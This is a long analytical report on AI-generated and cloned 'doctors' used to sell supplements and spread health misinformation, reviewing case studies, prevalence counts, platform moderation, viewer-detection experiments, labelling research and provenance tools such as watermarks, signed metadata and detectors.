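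The adverts they examined had 443 million impressions in the European Union. An impression is one showing of an advert, so far fewer people may have seen one. Ten million people who each saw 44 adverts would account for almost all of the impressions. The €400 million in Silverman's headline covers the whole business, and Antipov notes that nobody knows how much came from sales through fake doctors. The case is good evidence that invented doctors are commercially useful, but Hartman's pictures were stills, so it can't be used to count generated videos.

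On 20 November, after the journalists sent their questions, Kilo said it would suspend sales of five apps. It also promised to require genuine reviews, labels on synthetic content and evidence for medical claims. 15min's *Vartotojų apsaugos tarnyba apie „Kilo* reports that Lithuania's consumer protection authority thinks there may be signs of fraud, and its *„Kilo“ istorija* reports that law enforcement is also taking an interest.

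Much smaller sellers use the same approach. In October 2026 one Facebook page was running more than 200 adverts for an antifungal pen, some of them with AI-generated medical staff. Summers notes in *Fake AI doctors used to promote one-star antifungal treatment* that a diagram behind one "expert" showed a foot with four toes under the title "ANOTOLMARY FOOT". The seller's website claimed more than 50,000 satisfied customers on the review site Trustpilot, which had only two reviews, both with one star. Summers could not find the pen on Australia's register of approved medical products.

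Antipov also reports that a Guardian journalist tested how little such a campaign costs. In one working day, for less than £100 and without special technical skills, she made an online supplement shop and 12 synthetic characters to advertise it. She never opened the shop.

### Borrowing a real doctor's name

In August 2025 a colleague emailed David Taylor-Robinson, a University of Liverpool professor who works on children's health and inequality, to ask whether he knew he was on TikTok. He had no account, but someone had altered footage of him at a Public Health England conference to make him talk about "thermometer leg", supposedly a menopause symptom in which women stick one leg out of bed to cool down. At the end, the fake professor recommended a probiotic from Wellness Nest, an American supplement company, and mentioned a link in his profile.

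Full Fact's *Revealed* (2025) describes this case and several similar ones. The same account had posted eight videos of Duncan Selbie, the former head of Public Health England, who had spoken at the same conference. It had also made a Russian economist appear to talk about menopause, in a mixture of British and American accents. Whoever ran the account seems to have cared less about relevant expertise than about finding clear footage of someone who looked authoritative. Doctors who appear on video podcasts are easy targets because the podcasts provide such footage.

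It is much harder to establish who made money from the videos. Wellness Nest pays people to share links to its shop, and some of the links on accounts posting deepfakes contained what looked like referral codes. The company told Full Fact that the accounts were "100% unaffiliated" with it. It has also said that it has never used AI-generated content and is too small to monitor affiliates around the world. It did not say whether any of the links belonged to its affiliate scheme or had led to sales. There is therefore no proof that Wellness Nest ordered or paid for the deepfakes. Affiliate schemes make such proof hard to get because a shop can profit from adverts it did not make or request.

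Perumal's clone appeared in a paid advert designed to look like a news interview. According to SmarterArticles' *Your Doctor Is Being Cloned* (2026), the advert also used the likeness of the journalist Mike McRoberts and promised to reverse glaucoma, cataracts and dementia. Perumal learned of the advert from a stranger who warned her, and she contacted the police, the online safety agency Netsafe and two professional bodies. When she tried to report the advert to Meta, the form called for the web address of a Facebook post, which the advert didn't have.

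In August 2026, the Belgian university hospital UZ Gent warned that fake videos showed its doctors, including Piet Hoebeke, endorsing products the hospital had no connection to. UZ Leuven had already issued its own warning. CaraComp, a company that sells face-comparison software, reports both warnings in its article *That Doctor Selling You a Miracle Pill Online?* (2026).

*Deepfake doctors peddling bogus cures are becoming more convincing* (Pelley, 2026) reports that Canadian physicians warned in September that deepfake adverts were cheating patients out of money, and that there was still no clear way to get them taken down. According to MDBriefCase, doctors in Quebec had found their faces and voices in adverts for questionable products. It also describes a deepfake of an Australian diabetes specialist criticising a proven medicine. This kind of deepfake is potentially more dangerous than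 one selling useless vitamins, because a patient might stop taking a drug that works.

Sellers in Taiwan have repeatedly used the identities of some doctors. They have misused the identity of Da-Wen Lu, a glaucoma specialist, since at least 2022, well before convincing video was easy to make. Jin-Shing Chen, chief of surgery at National Taiwan University Hospital, estimates that more than a dozen campaigns have used his name. In one video, a generated likeness of Chen offers to contribute NT$100,000 of his own money so that more patients can afford herbal lozenges for scarred lungs. Chen has put up a notice outside his clinic saying that he does not sell medicine.

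Famous doctors are more useful to impersonate, but less famous ones are targeted too. Axios' *Doctors' growing AI deepfakes problem* (2026) describes fakes of CNN's Sanjay Gupta that promoted an Alzheimer's cure, and EBU Spotlight's *‘Deepfake epidemic’* covers the British surgeon Karan Rajan, who has 5.3 million followers on TikTok. Maurice Sholas, an American doctor who treats children, told AARP that he was new to TikTok when a friend sent him a video in which he appeared to sell vitamins.

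### A real doctor with an invented name

In a case that fits neither type, a group of accounts called Vitality Sphere gained millions of followers with AI-generated health videos. In one, a piece of broccoli shadowboxes while a narrator calls it the best vegetable for fighting cancer. The accounts credited their advice to "Dr. Kim Bado", a surgeon and health expert. His name also appeared on more than half a dozen books, one of which promised to help readers reverse type 2 diabetes naturally.

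Indicator, working with the German broadcaster NDR, identified the person behind the name as Hakim Bahdo, who heads the obstetrics and gynaecology department of a hospital in Saarland. One expert told the reporters that his online activity was at the limit of what the German professional code for doctors allows.

Checking whether a doctor exists is only a partial safeguard, as this case shows. A viewer who looked up Kim Bado in a medical register would presumably have found nobody and concluded that he was invented. Even if they had somehow found Bahdo's real qualifications, they still would not have known whether the diabetes advice was sound, because a gynaecologist's training does not guarantee it.

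### How common are these videos?

Several organisations have counted such videos or accounts, but they chose their material in very different ways:

| Who counted | How they chose the material | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Korea Health Promotion Institute | The 100 most-viewed YouTube videos on older people's health posted in April 2026 | 42 used AI, and 24 of those posed as doctors or other experts |
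| Hallam, a British marketing agency | About 50 top TikTok results for each of 25 search terms | 235 of 1,198 showed signs of AI |
| Maldita.es, Instagram | Profiles that appeared in users' feeds, then others among those profiles' followers | 250 accounts with 53.7 million followers |
| Maldita.es, Facebook | The same method | 232 accounts with 81.5 million followers |
| Maldita.es, YouTube | AI health channels, collected by language with a scraping tool | 1,046 channels with 1.84 billion views |
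| Science Feedback | A TikTok search for "doctor advice", then TikTok's suggestions of similar accounts | 18 accounts |

Only the Korean institute and Hallam started with a list of videos and then checked them for AI, so only their counts can give a percentage. Maldita.es and Science Feedback searched specifically for AI accounts, so their results show that many exist, but not what share of all health accounts they make up.

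In Korea, Kim (2026) reports in *할머니, 건강 유튜브 봐요?* that real experts appeared in only six of the 100 videos, while fake experts appeared in four times as many. Some of the AI videos had no label saying how they were made. The audience often looks for health information. In a survey by the same institute, 45.4% of people in their sixties did so at least once a week, although far more of them named internet portals (49.7%) than YouTube (14.4%) as a source.

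Hallam's results need more caution. In its *1 in 5 top tiktok videos in life impacting industries*, 40% of top results in health showed signs of AI, compared with 25% in education and 15% in finance. The health figure is the average of five search terms: "health tips" (84%), "fitness" (44%), "doctor advice" (28%), "nutrition tips" (24%) and "mental health tips" (18%). Without "health tips", the average is 28.5%.

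Hallam also counted "AI-assisted" videos. Its reviewers looked for signs such as synthetic voices, repetitive scripts, certain caption styles and AI-generated music, so a real nurse's video of herself might have counted if she had added AI music. Hallam does not estimate how often its reviewers were wrong or separately count videos featuring a fake doctor.

TikTok dismissed the findings as coming "from a marketing agency with commercial interests" and said they did not accurately reflect its platform, according to The Next Web's *AI-generated ‘doctors’ peddling fake cures on TikTok are a ‘huge danger’*. Hallam's commercial interests are a reason to read its method carefully, but pointing them out doesn't identify a mistake in the findings. EMARKETER's *TikTok’s AI-created health content raises new risks for platform users* notes that TikTok also removed examples the Guardian had flagged.

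TikTok does have a point about the platform as a whole. A share of top search results is not a share of all videos, because a search engine doesn't pick at random. Let $a$ be the share of AI videos among all health videos on a platform, and let $r$ be how many times as likely an AI video is to reach the top results as any other video. The share of AI videos in the top results is then

$$s = \frac{ar}{ar + (1-a)}.$$

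In Hallam's health searches on TikTok, 40% of the top results were AI videos. The share of all health videos that are AI-generated could be much lower or higher, depending on how likely AI videos are to reach the top, which nobody outside TikTok can easily measure. If they are ten times as likely as other videos to reach the top, they make up only about 6% of all health videos. If they are half as likely, they make up 57%. For someone who types "health tips" into TikTok, though, the top results matter more than the millions of videos that hardly anyone sees.

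Hallam's sample came from search results, which can rank a fairly new video above an older one with more views. The Next Web therefore misdescribes it as the most-viewed health videos on TikTok. The Korean institute ranked videos by views, but only among those on one subject posted in one month.

Hallam also emphasises that people shared AI videos about 9% more often than other videos, an average of 7,856 times compared with 7,221. But in the same data, the AI videos had 36% fewer likes and 37% fewer comments. A few viral videos can easily shift these averages, so the difference in shares is weak evidence that AI advice spreads further.

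### Followers and views are not people misled

Many of the accounts Maldita.es counted feature characters who don't claim to be doctors. Of the 232 Facebook accounts, 37 had doctor personas and 47 were pages of remedies and recipes, many of them illustrated with AI doctors. The other 148 featured figures such as healers, grandparents and Amish farmers, and had 70.7 million of the 81.5 million followers. On Instagram, Maldita.es judged that only 25 of the 250 profiles presented themselves as health professionals or were likely to be mistaken for them. Those 25 had 3.6 million of the 53.7 million followers.

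Fake doctors therefore account for a minority of this trade on Facebook and Instagram, at least in these collections. A psychologist whom Maldita.es consulted thinks that people who distrust conventional medicine may find a wise grandmother more convincing than a doctor. If so, stricter checks on accounts with "Dr" in their names would miss much of this trade.

Adding up followers also counts someone who follows ten of these accounts ten times. View totals can likewise count the same person more than once, and a few popular videos can account for much of the total. The 25 Instagram accounts had 397 million views in total, including more than 49 million for one video about dissolving kidney stones with coconut water, olive oil and lemon juice.

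A view also doesn't show that anyone believed the video. The 20 YouTube videos in the cancer investigation had 1.7 million views and 4,275 comments, and Maldita.es found that almost all the commenters seemed to think they were talking to a real doctor. Even if every comment came from a different person who believed the videos, that would be about one believer for every 400 views. Other viewers, convinced or not, may have left without commenting.

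View counts also leave out people who see a video's thumbnail, the still picture that advertises it in search results, but don't click. In the cancer videos, the worst claim, that all cancer would disappear within 24 hours, was in the thumbnail. The videos themselves mostly gave tips on diet and lowering risk.

### What happened when people reported the videos

Maldita.es tested YouTube's reporting system by reporting 20 of the cancer videos, one from each channel, as illegal content. YouTube acknowledged the reports and sometimes asked for more information, but all 20 videos were still online after 72 hours. The test was small, and YouTube may have removed some of the videos later. YouTube's rules forbid claims of a guaranteed cancer cure outside approved treatment, so these videos should have been fairly easy to judge.

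Taylor-Robinson's university reported the videos of him to TikTok, which replied that it had found no violation. After he and his children also reported them, TikTok restricted how widely it showed the videos but left them up. Full Fact emailed TikTok on 24 September 2025, more than six weeks after Taylor-Robinson first heard about the videos. TikTok then banned the account permanently and blamed the delay on a moderation error. By then the thermometer leg video had more than 365,000 views.

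After Park Yong-gap, a South Korean member of parliament, obtained the institute's figures and took up the matter, Google Korea reviewed 100 videos from 51 channels. According to Park's office, Google Korea closed ten channels that had broken YouTube's rules and deleted 31 videos on them. It also added AI labels to 13 videos that should already have had them, and stopped ten videos on five other channels from earning money.

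Meta acted against some of the 25 Instagram "doctors" after Maldita.es published its findings. Three of those accounts had carried Meta's blue badge, which is supposed to show that the company has verified the owner's identity. TikTok removed accounts that broke its impersonation rule after Science Feedback pointed them out.

Platforms seem to respond faster when a journalist or politician contacts them than when someone files an ordinary report. The evidence is skewed, because people whose complaints succeed at once have little reason to contact a fact-checker. But slow responses are a serious problem for a doctor like Perumal, who did everything that could reasonably be expected of her and still couldn't complete the reporting form.

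TikTok told Science Feedback that it had found 99.3% of the rule-breaking content it removed in the third quarter of 2025 before anyone reported it. This percentage covers only the content TikTok removed, so it could be the same even if TikTok had missed as many fake-doctor videos as it removed.

### Losses people have reported and harm they fear

The best evidence that patients lose money comes from clinics in Taiwan. Patients have come to Da-Wen Lu with products they bought after seeing his clone and asked whether they should take them. Wei-Ming Chen, the superintendent of Taipei Veterans General Hospital, says that some patients spend considerable sums on useless products and then make an appointment with him to find out whether the adverts were real. Both doctors are describing their own patients, so there is little reason to doubt that such purchases happen, but neither doctor gives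 an average loss or the number of people affected.

The products are often fairly harmless. Lu and Jin-Shing Chen say some of the eye drops may contain little more than saline, and many of the lung pills are mostly starch and flavouring. But the ingredient lists are incomplete and the factories are unknown, so nobody can be sure what a particular bottle contains.

Doctors worry more about patients who put off proper treatment. Jin-Shing Chen says that some people with cancer or chronic illness come to believe a cheap product will let them avoid conventional treatment, and may lose precious time before they learn the truth. In an Instagram video with 3.1 million views, a "cardiologist" told viewers that a drink of cinnamon, vinegar, lemon and turmeric meant they didn't have to spend thousands of dollars on insulin or metformin. Someone with type 1 diabetes who gave up insulin could die within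 days.

None of these investigations identifies a patient who was injured or died because of a generated video. This is only weak evidence that the videos are safe, because a patient who stops taking a medicine may not tell anyone why, and a doctor who treats the consequences may not ask about TikTok. John Whyte, the head of the American Medical Association (AMA), told Axios that deepfakes of doctors probably happen more often than we hear, because people are embarrassed.

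Some of the harm to the cloned doctors is documented. They have spent time on police reports, public denials and worried patients, and Taipei Veterans General Hospital has trained its switchboard staff to tell callers that its doctors don't sell medicine online. Lawsuits are so far only a possibility. Whyte thinks patients harmed by a counterfeit product could sue the doctor whose likeness was used to sell it, and the AMA wants guidance on whether malpractice or cyber insurance would help. The AMA has also drawn up a framework for dealing with physician deepfakes (Narang, 2026, *American Medical Association Shares Framework to Address the Escalating Risk*).

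Loss of trust is the hardest harm to measure. Wei-Ming Chen fears that patients who see respected doctors apparently talking nonsense will blame the profession rather than the people who made the videos. NHS England's medical director, Frankie Swords, says that many clinicians are seeing more patients who are worried and confused by false advice. This statement is based on clinical experience rather than a survey, and it covers all kinds of false advice. Clinics could find out how much of the problem comes from generated video by asking patients who bring in a suspicious product where they saw it, what they paid and whether they had stopped any prescribed treatment.

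## Can viewers recognise generated video, and does a label change what they believe?

In recent controlled experiments, viewers did somewhat better than chance at recognising generated video. These experiments are a better guide than the comments under fake doctors' videos, which can't show how many viewers were fooled.

Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Sure Enough to Share?*, recruited 973 American adults in November 2025. Each person watched 18 silent clips of everyday scenes about health, the environment or entertainment. Half were real, and the rest were generated with Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney. Participants classified 62.5% of the clips correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

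In *Synthetic Realities* (Sarfraz, Karim and Kim, 2025), 87 people judged whether 36 silent clips, each 8 to 12 seconds long, were real or generated. Half were real, and viewers answered correctly 60% of the time. They recognised as generated 79% of the clips that LTX Video had animated from a still picture, 49% of those in which Wan VACE had widened real footage beyond its original frame, and 43% of those that Veo 3 had made from text. Each method used a different model and contributed only six clips, so the differences could be due to the method, the model or the scenes.

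*DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing whether viewers can recognise fake doctors, because each clip shows one person speaking in public or to a camera. The clips last five seconds and have no sound. The generated ones came from Veo 3.1, Kling 3.0, Grok Imagine 1.0, LTX 2.3, HunyuanVideo 1.5 and two versions of Wan. Viewers correctly identified 52.6% of the generated clips and 76.0% of the real ones.

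### Accuracy and a lean towards "real"

In the study by Shykula and colleagues, viewers called 52.6% of the generated clips fake, but only 24% of the real ones. If they couldn't tell the difference, they would have called both kinds fake equally often. They could therefore tell the two apart to some extent, but they preferred to answer "real" when in doubt. Shykula and colleagues describe 52.6% as near chance and subtitle their paper "We Cannot Tell Fake From Real Anymore", which is too pessimistic given these results.

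Signal detection theory separates ability from this kind of preference. Let $H$ be the share of generated clips that viewers call generated, and $F$ the share of real clips that they call generated. Then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(H) + z(F)\,],$$

where $z$ converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that $z(0.5) = 0$ and $z(0.84)$ is about 1. A $d'$ of 0 means that viewers cannot tell the clips apart. A positive $c$ means that they lean towards "real". The average rates in the three experiments give these values:

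| Experiment | Generated clips caught | Real clips recognised | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xue and colleagues | 61.5% | 63.5% | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Sarfraz and colleagues | 57% | 64% | 0.53 | 0.09 |
| Shykula and colleagues | 52.6% | 76.0% | 0.77 | 0.32 |

By this measure, Shykula and colleagues' viewers were slightly better than the others at telling real clips from generated ones, although they caught the smallest share of fakes. The calculation also shows that Sarfraz and colleagues' participants answered "AI" for only about 46% of the clips, which contradicts the paper's claim of a general bias towards assuming that clips are synthetic. Real nature footage was the exception, with only 48% of answers identifying it as real.

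Viewers have nevertheless become worse at spotting fakes. Shykula and colleagues also tested two collections of deepfakes that mostly alter or animate a face instead of generating the whole scene. Viewers caught 74.5% of the fakes in one collection and 69.8% in the other, and were about as accurate on real clips. These results correspond to a $d'$ of roughly 1.2 to 1.4.

All three experiments left out sound, and a fake doctor's voice could give the video away or make it more convincing. The researchers also told people to look for fakes. *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?* (2026), an eye-tracking study of 40 people, found that viewers who know a clip may be generated start searching it for anomalies, which someone scrolling through TikTok may never do. In a 2023 experiment, *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, people who saw a deepfake among four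 real videos without a warning were no more likely to notice anything odd than people who saw only real ones. After a warning that at least one video was fake, 21.6% identified the deepfake as the only fake, and nearly half said more than one video was fake.

### Confidence and age

Verasight's *AI-generated video detection inspires confidence in seven-in-ten Americans* surveyed 1,000 American adults in November 2025 and found that 71% had at least some confidence that they could recognise generated video. Participants in Xue and colleagues' study expected to get 62% right on average, which was realistic. But they thought they were better at it than other people, and ranked themselves almost 13 percentile points too high.

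The least accurate quarter of participants expected to get 59% of the clips right and got 45%, while the most accurate quarter expected 64% and got 82%. Xue and colleagues compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which the least able people overrate themselves most. Luck is a simpler explanation for much of it, since many people in the bottom quarter were probably unlucky rather than less able. If everyone had the same ability, chance alone would give scores on 18 clips a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points, and the actual figure was 14.

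Older adults scored lower in the same experiment, but their confidence was not correspondingly lower. *AI virtual digital human influencers vs. human influencers* (Zhang, 2026) found similar confidence among 101 Chinese adults aged 60 or over, who rated their ability to recognise AI presenters at 3.97 out of 5 on average. Zhang then showed 12 other people health videos by real physicians and by avatars that reused the physicians' words. Most said in interviews that they struggled to tell them apart, and some relied on the platform's "suspected AI" notices. Zhang didn't measure their accuracy, and everyone in the study had already watched AI health videos, so the results may not apply to older people who have never seen one.

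### Does a generated speaker persuade as well as a real one?

*The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three experiments. In the second, most of the 275 participants watched a fictional official admit to taking a bribe, either in the actor's real performance or in a version with another man's face swapped in. A control group saw the real performance with noise covering the confession.

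The third experiment had 223 participants and used a video of a fictional vegan influencer confessing to eating meat. The influencer was played either by a real actor or by a fully generated AI copy trained on three minutes of footage of her. Both versions used the same script. The table shows the share of people who believed the person was guilty and cited the video as a reason.

| What people saw | Bribery | Eating meat |
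|---|---|---|
| Real video, no warning | 89.7% | 83.3% |
| Deepfake, no warning | 86.5% | 87.5% |
| Deepfake, general warning that deepfakes exist | 62.5% | not tested |
| Deepfake, specific warning that this video is one | 47.1% | 56.0% |
| Real video, general warning | 82.1% | not tested |
| Real video, wrongly flagged as a deepfake | 65.8% | 78.9% |
| Confession covered by noise | 10.4% | not tested |

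When people weren't warned, the deepfakes persuaded them about as well as the real videos did. Each of these groups had only 37 to 60 people, so the experiments could have missed a difference of ten percentage points. Still, the result fits Benadof and colleagues' much larger dental experiment, in which people intended to follow a realistic avatar's advice as closely as a real woman's.

Evidence on fake doctors is older and less direct. *Effects of Health-related Deepfakes on Misperceptions* (Lee and Hameleers, 2025) reports a May 2021 experiment on the false claim that drinking cold water after a meal causes cancer. The researchers attributed the claim to a fictional Dr. Sarah Jones of the World Health Organization and, for the video version, put a real doctor's face on a research assistant. The 308 participants, all American adults, rated their agreement with this claim and two related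 ones on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 3.10 after the video, 2.63 after a written version and 2.41 after an unrelated post about meteors.

The video therefore did some harm, although the average viewer still disagreed with the claims. Its advantage over text was only just statistically significant (p = 0.048) and may not hold for other subjects. In *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* (2025), an experiment with 443 people, political deepfakes planted false memories but were not consistently more effective than plain text. Lee and Hameleers didn't film a real doctor making the same claim, so their experiment can't show whether a fake doctor is as persuasive as a real one.

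Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Credibility of AI generated and human video doctors*, compared AI-generated and real doctors using still pictures rather than video. In Changsha, China, 294 people rated pictures of AI-generated doctors aged 25, 40 and 60, and a separate sample of 300 rated pictures of real doctors of the same ages. Out of a maximum of 15, the median scores from youngest to oldest were 10, 12 and 14 for the AI doctors and 11, 12 and 14 for the real ones.

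People in both samples trusted older doctors more, and trusted AI doctors about as much as human ones. The typical gap in trust between the oldest and youngest doctor was 3 points in both samples, so AI did not reduce the age bias overall. Liu and colleagues still conclude that AI doctors can help patients avoid age stereotypes, because heavy social media users showed less age bias towards the AI doctors. However, they did not assign people to the two samples at random, and the second sample used social media more heavily.

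### What a warning changes

In the bribery experiment, the specific warning removed about half of the deepfake's effect. It cut the share of people who found the official guilty because of the video from 86.5% to 47.1%, compared with 10.4% when noise covered the confession. Some of the people still influenced didn't believe the warning. But in the experiment about eating meat, half of the 30 people who saw the warning and agreed that the video was fake still used it to conclude that the influencer was guilty.

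This is less irrational than it sounds, because the characters were fictional and the video was nearly all that participants had to go on. Some may have been guessing how the story went, which Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge they can't rule out. Their warning also said only that the video was a deepfake, not that the confession was untrue.

*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026), a larger follow-up, addresses the second of these problems in two experiments with 1,250 British participants each. In the video, an avatar made with Synthesia claimed to have seen a politician drive away from a crash. A warning that the content was "likely to be false" reduced belief in the politician's guilt, but people who had read it still thought him guiltier than people who had never seen the video did. The story was again fictional, so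 it is unclear how much a warning would help against a false health claim, such as one about insulin, which viewers could compare with what their doctor has told them.

In the second experiment, a voice-over introduced the avatar either as Dr Anjali Patel, a respected local GP, or as a publicity-seeking socialite with fraud convictions. People believed the GP more, even though the accusation had nothing to do with medicine. The warning also lowered belief more for the GP, which is encouraging for the use of warnings on videos of cloned doctors. However, the socialite with a warning still had about half the effect of the GP without one.

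In the first experiment, British participants found the avatar more convincing with an Indian accent than with a British one. Spearing and colleagues suggest that people notice flaws in a synthetic voice more easily when they know the accent well. If so, patients who watch health videos in their second language could find fakes harder to spot.

An impersonated person's reputation may also stay damaged even after a correction changes what viewers believe. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes a study in which fact-checks failed to repair the damage deepfakes had done to politicians' reputations, and media-literacy warnings had almost no effect. A doctor impersonated in a video could face the same problem after patients learn it was fake.

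### Labels on honest videos and adverts

A hospital that labels its avatar video as AI-generated may lose some trust. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) cites 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people who disclosed their use of AI were trusted less, whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that a label made content seem less accurate but had limited effects beyond that. Neither result is specific to video. For written health information, *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025) found that trust depended on both the stated source and the actual one.

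Research on still images suggests that a label's wording matters. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) reports that people understand "AI generated" as a description of how a picture was made, but take "deepfake" or "manipulated" to mean that someone wants to mislead them. *Unspectacular Feed* describes an experiment in which readers responded better to generated news pictures when the publisher said it had used them to protect someone's privacy than when it said it had used them to save money. They still trusted the publisher less than when it used photographs. In *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), labels affected how people processed pictures of faces as soon as the pictures appeared, so a wrong label may mislead people before they have looked closely.

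A hospital could therefore replace "made with AI" with a label that identifies who is responsible for the advice, such as "Dr. Ahmed wrote and checked this script, and an avatar presents it". It would be easy to test whether the longer label preserves trust better.

Advertisers have less reason to disclose such details, and a label may do little to protect their customers. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports two experiments in which 2,012 people shopped with chatbots, some of which steered them towards sponsored products. Disclosure labels modelled on those in online shops were not enough to make people aware of the persuasion. Shoppers the chatbots had persuaded stood by their choices as often as the others did.

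These results may not apply to video, because a video advert can't adapt its arguments to each shopper as a chatbot can. A field test could randomly assign customers to see a filmed advert, a generated one, or a generated one with a label, and record clicks, purchases and refunds. It should include both honest and misleading adverts, because a label that reduces sales would be helpful if the product is a useless supplement but harmful if it is an effective medicine.

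### When people stop believing genuine videos

Labels can also make people doubt real footage. In *Seeing Is Not Believing*, Wolf, Samaradivakara and colleagues (2026) showed some of their 100 participants clips that were clearly disclosed as generated, and the others real clips. Both groups then watched real clips. Those who had seen generated clips first doubted the authenticity of the later videos more and were less confident in their own judgement.

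Wrong labels do similar damage. When Clark and Lewandowsky flagged the real bribery confession as a deepfake, the share of participants who found the official guilty because of the confession fell from 89.7% to 65.8%. The general warning also reduced belief in the real confession, without making people more likely to think it was fake. Clark and Lewandowsky therefore advise against general warnings. Specific warnings may have a drawback too. Spearing and colleagues cite research in which people assumed unlabelled content was accurate because other items were labelled. This would be a serious problem if platforms miss many fakes.

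It isn't clear whether these doubts last. Most of these experiments took a few minutes and measured opinions immediately afterwards, and many used a single video. Someone who follows an invented doctor for six months may come to trust him like an acquaintance, or may eventually notice that his hands look wrong. Viewers who see labels repeatedly could become more careful or stop noticing them. *High- versus low-anthropomorphic-cue packages and health-information trust*, an experiment in which 540 people watched a disclosed AI health video, says that its single session can't model repeated exposure. Zhang followed up three weeks after the videos, but with only 18 people.

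How often viewers mistake generated videos for real ones, or genuine videos for generated ones, depends on how common generated videos are. Suppose people watch 1,000 health videos and judge them as accurately as Shykula and colleagues' participants did. If 50 of the videos are generated, viewers take about 24 of them for real and judge 228 genuine ones to be generated. If 400 are generated, they take 190 for real and judge 144 genuine ones to be generated. The two errors are equally common when about a third of the videos are generated.

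Believing a dangerous claim is usually a worse mistake than doubting a genuine video, unless the doubt leads people to ignore all medical advice. A patient who doubts a genuine hospital video can ask a nurse, but one who believes a fake doctor has no reason to ask anyone. Lee and Hameleers found a hint of this. Among people who read the false cancer claim, those who cared most about preventing cancer were the most willing to check it, but among those who saw the fake doctor, caring more did not make them more willing.

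## Can watermarks, metadata and detectors show where a video came from?

Software might help a patient who can't tell by eye that a doctor in a video is fake. Some generators hide a watermark in the picture and sound, and some tools attach provenance metadata, a signed record of how they made the file. Detectors estimate from the content alone whether a video is generated. All these methods can provide useful evidence, but people easily misread the results, especially when the software finds nothing.

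### A watermark in the picture and sound

Google's watermark, SynthID, dates from 2023. By May 2026 it was in more than 100 billion images and videos, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) explains how it works for still pictures. Once the generator has finished a picture, a neural network called an encoder changes it slightly, in a way people shouldn't notice. A matching decoder can later look for these changes without needing the original. A stronger mark survives more everyday changes to the file but is more likely to spoil the picture.

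Google also has to choose how much evidence the decoder needs before it reports a watermark. Gowal and colleagues tested one version at a setting where the decoder wrongly reports a mark in about one in 1,000 unmarked pictures.

SynthID marks each frame of a video and, separately, its soundtrack. In an example from Google, the Gemini app detects the mark in the soundtrack between 10 and 20 seconds but not in the picture. A filmed lecture with some generated narration could produce this result. The app accepts files up to 90 seconds long.

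A positive result is strong evidence that a tool using SynthID made or edited at least part of the video. It doesn't show that the video is misleading, because a hospital can use the same tool to make an accurate one. The public checker also covers output from partners OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao, with Apple to follow, according to Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID*.

A negative result is much weaker evidence than a positive one, because the video could come from a generator that doesn't use SynthID. Watermarks and metadata can also be lost or removed, so a missing mark doesn't show that someone filmed the video.

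Ruling out every generator would require many checkers. According to a September 2026 comparison by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), public checkers from Google, OpenAI, Meta and TikTok each look mainly for their owner's marks. OpenAI's did not yet accept video. In August, Indicator found checkers for only six of thirteen companies and fooled five of them.

### A signed record attached to the file

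The main standard for signed records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body that Microsoft helped to found. According to C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026), a compatible tool records that the file is new and AI-generated, which tool made it, and when. It then signs the record and embeds it in the file.

The signature makes later changes detectable. In simplified form, the tool calculates a short code, or hash, from the video $v$ and adds it to the record $r$. It then signs both with a secret key:

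$$h = H(v), \qquad s = \operatorname{Sign}_{\text{secret}}(r, h).$$

Software checks a video by recalculating $h$ from the copy it received and testing the signature $s$ with the matching public key. The hash will not match if someone has altered a frame, and the signature will fail if someone has changed "generated" to "filmed" in the record.

C2PA calls a record "valid" if nobody has altered it or the video since signing, and "trusted" if the signer is also on C2PA's list. If the software finds no record, either the tool that made the video never attached one or it was lost later. Missing records are still very common for genuine video, since only 54 products from 31 companies had passed C2PA's conformity tests by May 2026.

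Even a trusted record doesn't show that a video's claims are true, as Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) emphasise in the Microsoft study *Media Integrity and Authentication*. If a supplement company films an actor in a white coat saying that its capsules cure diabetes, then signs the file, the record could be accurate about the camera, date and company, but the capsules still wouldn't cure diabetes. A signer can also enter false information when adding a record to an old file. The record is therefore useful mainly to someone who knows the signer and has reason to trust them.

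### Inferring the origin from the content

A detector can work without the cooperation of the video's maker. Some detectors look for faint patterns in the pixels, and others for unusual changes from frame to frame. Newer ones use a vision-language model, which can also produce a written explanation of the result. A positive result means that the video resembles generated videos in the features the detector measures. A generated video may lack those features, and so get a negative result, if its generator is too new for the detector.

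As with human viewers, the reliability of an alarm also depends on how common generated videos are. Suppose a detector catches 95% of generated videos and wrongly flags 5% of real ones. If a share $p$ of all the videos is generated, the share of alarms that are right is

$$\frac{0.95\,p}{0.95\,p + 0.05\,(1-p)}.$$

For 1,000 videos, this gives the following results.

| Share generated | Generated videos caught | Real videos flagged | Alarms that are right |
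|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 19 of 20 | 49 of 980 | 28% |
| 11% | about 105 of 110 | about 45 of 890 | 70% |
| 42% | 399 of 420 | 29 of 580 | 93% |

The highest share, 42%, comes from the Korean audit of popular videos on older people's health. The 11% comes from a study, described below, of social media posts on subjects such as war, floods and politics. At a share of 2%, a platform that labelled every flagged video would wrongly label more than two genuine videos for each generated one it caught.

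A video that the detector passes is more likely to be real when generated videos are rare. If 2% of the videos checked were generated, about 0.1% of those it passed would be generated, compared with 3.7% if the share were 42%.

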